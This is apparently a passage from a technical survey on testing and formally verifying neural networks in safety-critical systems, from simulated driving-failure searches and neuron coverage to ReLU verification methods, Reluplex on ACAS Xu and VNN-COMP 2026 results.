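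A guided search can only find failures that its settings can express. If the program cannot put stickers on signs, for example, it cannot find failures caused by stickers. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users generally choose these settings themselves, without drawing directly on crash records. Legend is one program that does start from accident reports, and Chen and colleagues compared it with their own program in a second test, this time on the full city map. Legend found its first collision in 11 steps, against 20 for their program, but over the whole run it found only 110 collisions of 11 types, against 178 of 13. They suggest that more varied accident reports might improve Legend.

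### Whether simulated failures recur in reality

Finding 310 collisions in a simulator is useful only if some of them could happen on a road. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested this with a small model car on indoor tracks and with simulated copies of the car and tracks. They tried two driving systems, each of which had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. One was a single network, trained on real camera images, that turned each image directly into driving commands. The other was modular, with separate components for detecting obstacles from laser-type distance measurements, planning a path and following it.

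On an easy course, both systems succeeded everywhere. On a harder course, and in a second room that the network had not seen in training, the simulator was often wrong:

| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures of the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, harder course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Single network, second room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
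| Modular system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulator produced five failures that did not occur in reality and missed seven that did. The missed failures are more dangerous, because a team that investigates only simulated failures will never look for them.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight runs then succeeded, both in simulation and with the real car. The failures therefore came from obstacle detection, and the simulator's unrealistically clean sensor data had hidden the problem. Mixed reality avoids this by using a real car with real sensors and adding only certain virtual objects, such as obstacles, to the sensor data. Putting the real car into a fully simulated scene worked less well. The single network still failed all five runs on the harder course, and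 the modular system failed two of eight.

This is a small experiment with a toy-sized car, and a commercial simulator might do better. Still, the experiment's main finding fits what engineers report. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found that participants judge a simulator by what it is used to test. A simulator that is good enough for testing how a car plans its path may be unsuitable for testing what it detects. A search over other vehicles' movements, like that of Chen and colleagues, is therefore more reliable than a simulated search for missed stop signs.

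A simulator can also give different outcomes when it repeats the same run. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes this problem from the gap between simulation and reality. Testers should therefore repeat a simulated failure several times before building a physical test around it. They should then stage at least one failure of each type on a test track, along with a sample of scenarios that the detector passed in simulation. For stop signs, inserting artificial signs into real video from the car's camera would be a cheaper first step.

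Simulation can show the effect of a single change even when its absolute results do not carry over to the real world. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests in the CARLA simulator, pairs each unfamiliar situation with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic. If a driving system handles only the familiar version, the change between them probably caused the failure. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

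### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

All these methods need a way to recognise a failure. This is easy in a simulator, because the program stores the position of every object. Real recordings need labels, and a fleet of cars records far more video than anyone can label. A metamorphic test avoids the need for labels by comparing the model's outputs on two related inputs.

The testers need unlabelled images, a way of altering them, and a relation that should hold between the model's outputs before and after the change. For example, if they shift a picture 20 pixels to the right, the detector's box should move 20 pixels to the right. If they darken the picture slightly, the box should not move. They run the detector on both versions and collect the pairs that break the relation. In each of these pairs, at least one answer is wrong, although the test does not show which.

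Ashmore and colleagues describe two such tools for self-driving cars. DeepTest adds artificial fog or lens distortion to road images and checks that the output stays the same. DeepRoad runs the same check on scenes altered by a generative network. The method also suits models whose correct output is hard to measure. For example, testers can check that the stopping-distance network never predicts a shorter distance when only the rain increases, which requires no braking tests on wet roads.

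A metamorphic test does not catch consistent errors, so a detector that misses a sign in both the original picture and the foggy one passes. The relation being tested may also be false. If the fog is thick enough to hide the sign, "no sign" is the correct answer for the altered picture, and the test raises a false alarm. The fog limits from a sweep, or a check on whether people can still see the sign, help testers decide how far to alter the images.

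### Measuring how thorough the tests are

Any of these methods could go on indefinitely, so testers need some sign that they have tested enough. For ordinary software, they often measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. This is nearly useless for a neural network, since almost any image runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead, the units that make up the network. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input. For a set of tests *T* and a network with *N* neurons:

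$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons whose output exceeds } t \text{ for some } x \in T}{N}$$

DeepXplore presents neuron coverage as a good measure of how thorough a test is. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images reached coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. This seemed to leave room for further tests to reach the remaining neurons.

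Later work undermined the idea that high neuron coverage means a thorough test. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) recounts a demonstration in which 25 random MNIST images, slightly altered, covered every neuron of a network, though 25 images are too few for a thorough test. How easily a test set reaches full coverage depends heavily on the network and the threshold.

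Researchers responded with finer measures, which *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews. One divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside that range. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) checked several such measures against the faults that test sets exposed and found that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

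Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier study and confirmed that coverage-guided searches find fewer defects than gradient-based attacks. They also found that retraining a network on the results of gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-guided searches had found. Coverage-guided searches may therefore find failures that other methods miss, even though the coverage score is weak evidence of safety. The dispute continues in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), which critically reviews a newer criterion that measures coverage layer by layer.

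No single measure of test completeness has become standard. Some researchers measure how varied the test images are, without looking inside the network. Others use mutation testing, in which they deliberately damage a model or its training program and count how many of the damaged versions the tests detect. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues measure completeness against the requirements. They mention neuron coverage as a way to spot unusual inputs, but they require the results to cover the relevant dimensions of variation and their combinations. For the stop-sign detector, these dimensions are fog, rain, glare and the other factors in MLR2. A test set with no foggy pictures could activate every neuron in the network and still leave every combination that includes fog untested.

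## How a property of a neural network is proved

Verifiers prove a property for every input in a set by calculating with the network's parameters instead of running the network on examples. They can do this because many networks are made of simple parts.

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

The most common of these parts is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It takes a weighted sum *z* of the values from the previous layer and outputs:

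$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The unit outputs a positive sum *z* unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. It is called active when *z* is positive and inactive when negative.

The following network is small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(z_2)$$

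Suppose verifiers want to know whether the output *y* always stays at or below 3, 2.5 or 1.5. Once they know the signs of *z₁* and *z₂*, the network reduces to a linear formula:

| Sign of *z₁* | Sign of *z₂* | Output *y* |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2*x₁* |
| positive | negative | *x₁* + *x₂* |
| negative | positive | *x₁* − *x₂* |
| negative | negative | 0 |

The square of possible inputs therefore splits into four triangles, with one linear formula for each. A network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Many of these may never occur, but the number of linear pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, two units are enough to compute:

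$$t(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *t* rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two pieces. If *t* is the input to another layer of the same kind, each piece splits in two, which makes four. Twenty such layers have only 40 units but more than a million pieces.

### Three answers and the worst case

A verification tool returns one of three answers: "holds", "violated" (normally with a counterexample) or "unknown". A *sound* tool never reports "holds" for a property that is false. A *complete* tool always returns "holds" or "violated" if it has enough time. Soundness alone is easy, since a tool that always returns "unknown" is sound.

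Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that a property holds is much harder to check, because verification tools do not usually produce a proof that a separate program can follow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by the organisers of an annual competition for these tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), describes requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

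Complete tools for ReLU networks have to decide whether some input that meets one set of linear conditions produces an output that meets another. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

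The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "at least one of *q₁*, *q₂* and *q₃* is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

$$1 - \text{ReLU}\big(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big)$$

For each clause, the network computes a value that equals 1 if any of the clause's three terms is true and 0 if none is. Where a clause contains "not *q*", the network uses 1 − *q*. A few more ReLUs keep each input close to 0 or 1. The output is the sum of the clause values, so a puzzle with 50 clauses has a solution exactly when the output can reach 50. A tool that quickly verified every network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

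This result concerns the worst case and does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Still, users of a complete tool should expect some properties to take impractically long. The competition also uses the construction in one of its benchmarks, which encodes 100 random puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks. The organisers know the right answers, so they can catch tools that give wrong ones.

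### Bounding the output

The quickest way to attempt a proof is *interval propagation*. The tool starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a weighted sum have lower limits *lᵢ* and upper limits *uᵢ*, weights *wᵢ* and a constant *b*, the largest possible sum is:

$$b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i\, u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\, l_i$$

Swapping the limits gives the smallest value. In the example, *z₁* and *z₂* each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and *y* lies between 0 and 4. This range does not prove that *y* is at most 3, so the answer is "unknown".

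The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as unrelated. In fact, they can't both equal 2, since *z₁* equals 2 only when *x₂* is 1 and *z₂* equals 2 only when *x₂* is −1. In a deep network, such errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer. The method is fast, though, taking only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. Suppose *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*. The graph of the ReLU is flat from *l* to 0 and then rises to the height *u*, so a straight line joining its two ends never passes below it:

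$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

With *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, the line is 0.5*z* + 1. Using it for both units gives:

$$y \le (0.5 z_1 + 1) + (0.5 z_2 + 1) = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The two appearances of *x₂* cancel, which interval propagation could not take into account. This proves that *y* is at most 3, but still does not prove that it is at most 2.5.

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, apply this idea to deeper networks. They start with a formula for the output in terms of the last layer's units and replace each unit with a linear bound. This gives a formula in terms of the layer before, and they repeat the step until only the inputs remain. If the range of a ReLU's input is entirely positive or negative, the ReLU is already linear over that range and needs no approximation.

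The methods also need lines below the ReLU, for instance when a later layer subtracts its output. Any line *αz* with a slope *α* between 0 and 1 works, but the slope affects the bound. In the example, the line gives *y* ≥ 2*αx₁*, which can be as low as −2*α*. A slope of 1 therefore proves only that *y* is at least −2, whereas a slope of 0 proves that *y* is never negative. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, searches for the best slopes by adjusting them in small steps, much as training adjusts a network's parameters.

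Other tools represent a layer's possible values as a geometric shape. CORA and PyRAT, for example, use zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that record which inputs the units have in common. All these methods are sound, because each step can only overestimate the possible outputs, but none is complete on its own, since the overestimate may be too large to prove a property that is true.

### Splitting a problem into cases

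To prove that *y* is at most 2.5, the verifiers can check the four combinations of signs. The formulas in the table (2*x₁*, *x₁* + *x₂*, *x₁* − *x₂* and 0) are all at most 2 for inputs between −1 and 1, so the property holds, and 2 is the true maximum.

Checking every combination is infeasible for a network with hundreds of units. *Branch and bound* avoids most of them by calculating a bound before each split. In the example, the bound before any split is 3, which is too high, so the tool splits on the sign of *z₁*.

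If *z₁* is negative, its ReLU outputs zero, and *y* is at most 0.5*z₂* + 1, which is at most 2. This bound holds for either sign of *z₂*, so the tool doesn't need to split this case further. If *z₁* is positive, the bound is *z₁* + 0.5*z₂* + 1, which can still reach 3, so the tool splits again on *z₂*. The output is then either 2*x₁* or *x₁* + *x₂*, and neither exceeds 2.

The proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, settling one case with 100 undecided units removes up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs. The method is complete for ReLU networks because, in the worst case, it fixes every sign and only linear problems remain.

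A tool can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of *x₂* into four strips of width 0.5, interval propagation gives a bound of 2.5 on each, which is enough. For a strip from *c* to *d*, *z₁* is at most 1 + *d* and *z₂* is at most 1 − *c*, so the bound on *y* is 2 + (*d* − *c*), which exceeds 2 by the width of the strip. The true maximum of *y* is 2, but interval propagation cannot prove this however thin the strips are.

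Splitting inputs is also impractical when there are many of them. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a 32 × 32 pixel colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷². PyRAT therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the units of larger ones, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

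The remaining property, that *y* is at most 1.5, is false. The input (1, 0) makes both *z₁* and *z₂* equal to 1, so *y* is 2. Many tools look for such a counterexample first, often with the gradient attacks that testers use, because finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, shows what a verifier can do without splitting. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the property. In the competition's main track, it found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, found 1,182 and proved 1,982. Hardware probably explains part of the difference, since only the winner used a graphics processor. Even so, it seems that attacks find most of the counterexamples, while most of the proofs need more elaborate methods.

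### Logical constraints and mixed-integer programs

Verifiers can also hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. For the example, the statements are the input ranges, the formulas for *z₁*, *z₂* and *y*, a rule for each ReLU, and the opposite of the property:

$$a_1 = \begin{cases} z_1 & \text{if } z_1 \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad a_2 = \begin{cases} z_2 & \text{if } z_2 \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad y = a_1 + a_2 > 2.5$$

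If no values satisfy all the statements, the property holds. If some do, the input among them is a counterexample. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that a solver handles weighted sums easily, but that the "if" in each ReLU quickly causes an exponential increase in the number of cases to explore.

A *mixed-integer program* replaces each "if" with a variable *b* that must be 0 or 1. When *z* lies between −2 and 2, four inequalities make *a* equal to ReLU(*z*):

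$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le 2b, \qquad a \le z + 2(1 - b)$$

Setting *b* to 1 forces *a* to equal *z*, and setting *b* to 0 forces *a* to be 0. The solver then searches for the largest possible *y*.

Such solvers usually start by letting *b* take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two inequalities then gives 2*a* ≤ *z* + 2, or *a* ≤ 0.5*z* + 1, which is the line from the linear relaxation. If the bound is too high, the solver tries *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 separately. For this network, solving a mixed-integer program therefore amounts to branch and bound with the same relaxation.

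This also shows why a tight range for every unit matters. Katz and colleagues wrote their mixed-integer programs with one very large constant in place of the 2. With a constant of 1,000, the starting line would be 0.5*z* + 500, which barely limits *y*. For some small networks, α,β-CROWN first calculates tight ranges for the units, then passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

For the worked network, the methods compare as follows:

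| Method | Result for the maximum of *y* | Sound | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | at most 4 | yes | no |
| Linear relaxation | at most 3 | yes | no |
| Branch and bound on signs | exactly 2 | yes | yes |
| SMT or mixed-integer solver | exactly 2 | yes | yes |
| Attack or sampling | at least 2 | proves nothing | no |

The table assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited time. Even under those assumptions, not every competition entry is sound. SobolBox, for example, estimates the range of outputs from samples and may then report that a property holds. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound".

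### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The study that made this kind of verification widely known used the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system was designed around a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes.

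Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Six hidden layers contain 300 ReLUs in total. The network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine.

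Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because faulty advice could still occur between the tested points. Covering every point was difficult because the inputs to 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of signs, and previous tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

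The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems. It represents each ReLU by two variables, the input sum *z* and the output *a*, and temporarily lets *a* differ from the correct output for *z*. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the approach as handling the linear constraints eagerly and the ReLUs lazily.

To refute the claim that *y* is at most 1.5 in the worked network, a search of this kind might look for an output of at least 1.6. It starts with every variable at zero and makes these repairs:

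1. The output is too low, so it raises *a₁* to 1.6.
2. Now *a₁* does not match *z₁*, which is still 0. It raises *z₁* to 1.6 by setting *x₁* to 1 and *x₂* to 0.6.
3. These inputs make *z₂* equal 0.4, so it raises *a₂* from 0 to 0.4.

Every constraint now holds, with *y* equal to 2, so the search has found the counterexample (1, 0.6) without splitting on any sign. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the range of each variable. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter ranges fixed the signs of all the others.

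When a series of splits leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies which split caused it. If the contradiction appears after the eighth split but the fifth caused it, the solver can undo the last three at once instead of trying their alternatives.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties of two networks, with a four-hour limit per property. Two solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi was quick on the properties it could solve without splitting and ran out of time on all the others.

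They then checked ten more realistic properties. The times are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex finished:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, violated for 35 | 23 |
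| 3. For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear" | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4. For a slower intruder straight ahead and moving away, the advice is never "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. For an intruder sufficiently far away, the advice is "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
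| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. For a nearby intruder, the advice changes from "weak right" to "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. For a far-away intruder, the advice is "clear" (on a different network) | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

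Reluplex checked 171 combinations of network and property. It proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and did not finish the other five. The 166 finished cases took about ten days of computing.

Not every refutation revealed a fault. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were later judged acceptable, so the property was stricter than it needed to be. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and may therefore advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 did expose a fault, because the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

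Proof time depends heavily on the size of the input set. Reluplex did not finish Property 7, which covers every direction and heading and distances from zero to about 60,000 feet. The researchers also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network. For one of them, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01 in the network's units. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. In a small region, the inputs to most ReLUs cannot change sign, so Reluplex has few ReLUs to split into separate cases.

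Global robustness requires that any two inputs close to each other produce similar scores. To check this, the solver has to analyse two copies of the network at once, with twice as many ReLUs and no small input region to restrict them. In tests, this worked only for small networks.

Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but Katz and colleagues implemented it with rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its figures if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledge that these precautions do not guarantee soundness.

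The ten proofs cover only what the network advises at one moment. They do not show that aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move after each piece of advice. Katz and colleagues suggest combining Reluplex with earlier work in which other researchers analysed the lookup table for situations where no collision can occur.

### Current tools on the same networks

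The competition still uses the 45 networks and ten properties. It now checks each of the first four properties on all 45 networks, which, with the other six properties, makes 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues give the tools 116 seconds for each problem, so the whole set takes no more than six hours. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network for the cases of property 1 that it finished.

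α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 competition's main track, which includes the ACAS Xu set. Better algorithms account for only part of the progress since 2017, because most of the tools now run on graphics processors that can work on many cases at the same time.

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, which is small by the competition's current standards. Two participants, Li and Nguyen, consider many of the competition's older problems either too easy or too hard to tell good tools apart. They have written a program, ReluSplitter, that makes existing problems harder, including some from ACAS Xu. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more ReLUs whose signs can vary, which can make the network much harder to verify.

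### Training a network to make proofs easier

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove. In *certified training*, they calculate bounds on the network's output for a small region around each training image, usually by interval propagation. They then penalise the network for the worst answer that the bounds allow. Adversarial training, which is more common, penalises only the worst answer that an attack finds. It can make a network more robust without making that robustness easy to prove.

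Interval propagation gives the network in the worked example a maximum output of 4, although the true maximum is 2. If certified training replaced both sums with *z* = *x₁*, the output would be 2 ReLU(*x₁*), and interval propagation would give the exact maximum of 2. But the new network would ignore *x₂*. For the input (0, 1), it would output 0, where the original outputs 1. If the task depends on *x₂*, the new network would perform worse, even though it would be easier to verify.

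The same trade-off appears in real networks. In the 2026 competition report, Kaulen gives results for networks trained to classify the small pictures in CIFAR-10. The training method, MTL-IBP, mixes a penalty from attacks with a penalty from interval bounds. Kaulen then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove local robustness around 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each pixel value could change by up to 2 or up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255:

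| Permitted change | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Networks with ordinary training classify well over 90% of these pictures correctly. Training for the smaller change therefore lowers accuracy by several percentage points, and training for the larger one lowers it by more than 30. Even a change of 8 is about half the pixel bound of 0.06 in Hawkins and colleagues' example, and that bound was too small to cover a streak of rain.

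The unfinished proofs also make the networks hard to compare. For the smaller change, the standard network appears more robust than the wide one, with 66.0% of properties proved against 60.3%. But if all the properties with unfinished proofs are true, the wide network leads by 74.6% to 72.6%. A low percentage proved can mean that a network is fragile or only that its proofs take too long.

Certified training seems a poor choice for a stop-sign detector. The detector would probably miss more signs on clear days, and the proofs would cover only very small changes to individual pictures. For a network with a few numerical inputs, such as the one that predicts stopping distance, the loss of accuracy may be small enough to accept. In either case, the developers decide whether to use certified training.

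### Verifying decision trees

Some machine-learning models are much easier to verify than neural networks. A *decision tree* applies a series of tests to its inputs, such as whether the speed is below 20 metres per second, and the results lead to a leaf that holds the output. When every test compares one input with a fixed number, the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. Verifiers list the leaves whose boxes overlap the input set and check their outputs. This method is sound and complete, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

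Developers usually get better predictions by adding the outputs of many trees. Suppose two trees predict a car's stopping distance. One gives 40 metres for speeds below 20 metres per second and 70 metres for higher speeds. The other corrects this by adding 25 metres on a wet road and nothing on a dry one at the lower speeds, and 10 metres in all weather at the higher speeds.

Verifiers can prove that the prediction never exceeds 90 metres by checking the combinations of tree outputs that can occur, which give 40, 65 and 80 metres. Adding the largest output of each tree gives an upper bound of 70 + 25 = 95 metres, which is too high to prove the property. No input reaches that bound, because one tree outputs 70 only at high speeds and the other outputs 25 only at low speeds.

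The number of combinations again grows exponentially with the number of trees. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, the same as the number of sign combinations for 300 ReLUs. The worst case is just as hard, because a tree with three questions can represent one clause of the logic puzzle that Katz and colleagues used. With one tree for each clause, finding the largest possible sum of the trees' outputs solves the puzzle.

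Verifiers can combine the trees in small groups. Within each group, they discard the combinations of leaves whose boxes do not overlap and find the largest sum among the rest. Adding up the groups' results gives a sound upper bound. If the bound is too high, they merge groups and repeat the calculation, and the bound becomes exact once all the trees are in one group. They can also use a mixed-integer program in which a 0-or-1 variable for each leaf shows whether the input reaches it.

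Developers can sometimes make a proof unnecessary by building the property into the model. XGBoost, a widely used program for training sums of trees, can constrain the prediction so that it never falls as a chosen input rises. A stopping-distance model trained this way meets the monotonicity requirement for speed by construction, and verifiers only need to confirm that the finished trees satisfy the constraint. Trees work well on tables of numbers but poorly on raw camera images, so they can't realistically replace the network in a stop-sign detector.

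## What current proof tools can handle and what a proof leaves open

Thirteen proof tools competed in VNN-COMP, the annual neural-network verification competition, in July 2026. α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck, a new entrant that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Ladner and colleagues used 24 sets of problems in the main track and six in an extended track. A year earlier, Kaulen and colleagues had ranked seven tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

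In both years, a tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. This scoring suits safety work, where a false proof does more harm than a missing one. In 2026, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 problems about sentences correctly and 86 incorrectly, which left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero for that set. If it had answered "unknown" to those 86, it would have overtaken PyRAT for third place.

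These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets:

| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
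| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and 207 of those involved images. The shares solved do not show how many ordinary pictures a tool could handle, though. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets had removed the pictures for which a simple method already gave a proof.

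The traffic-sign set is the closest to the stop-sign detector. It tests whether a network still recognises a sign when every pixel may change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. No tool proved this property for any of the 45 problems, mostly because the property was false. The two more accurate networks recognise over 95% of German signs in ordinary tests, so a good test score is weak evidence that a network has this property.

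Another set uses a detector that, like the stop-sign detector, draws boxes. It is a version of YOLOv2, a well-known object detector, with the main part replaced by a much smaller network. The property requires at least one box to keep reporting the same object when the pixels change slightly. α,β-CROWN proved it in 66 of 72 cases, but the pictures are only 52 × 52 pixels, and a high-definition frame has 767 times as many.

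### The largest networks and transformers

VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network in the competition. Its 18 problems involve changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, yet it left unresolved 77 of the 200 problems on transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends at least as much on the kind of calculation and the size of the disturbance.

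Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, use attention to calculate how much each part of the input should influence every other part. This involves multiplying values that all depend on the input, which is harder to bound than a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. To make proofs feasible, the designers of the competition's transformers used only two or three layers and replaced a standard step that rescales the values. These networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The property being checked allows each pixel to change by one brightness step out of 255.

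Proofs about language models cover even less of the model's behaviour. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and in the second layer of the larger GPT-2 medium. Representing every possible value in full would take about 590,000 terms for each attention score, but a shortcut reduces the check to about a second per sample. The results for the first layer cover 480 queries from five text samples. The bounds do not show whether the text the model produces is true or safe.

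A more basic obstacle to a proof about every possible text is the number of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit texts and read the answers would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A proof becomes feasible only if a rule or formula describes the permitted texts. An alternative is to bound how much any change in the input can affect the output, but such bounds become too loose as they compound across layers. If each of 12 layers could double a change, for example, the bound would allow it to grow 4,096-fold.

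*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies CORA to language models, notes that tools usually give up completeness to handle large networks. These tools can still prove some properties, but they return "unknown" more often.

### Networks that control a machine

The Reluplex proofs for ACAS Xu covered a single piece of advice, not the flight that follows. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers networks together with the machines they control. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) to 12 such systems, without ranking the tools.

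One system is a cruise controller run by a neural network with five layers of 20 units each. When the car in front brakes suddenly, the controller must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. The proof must cover five seconds, with the network making a decision every tenth of a second. Another system uses nine small networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft must never come within both 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another aircraft.

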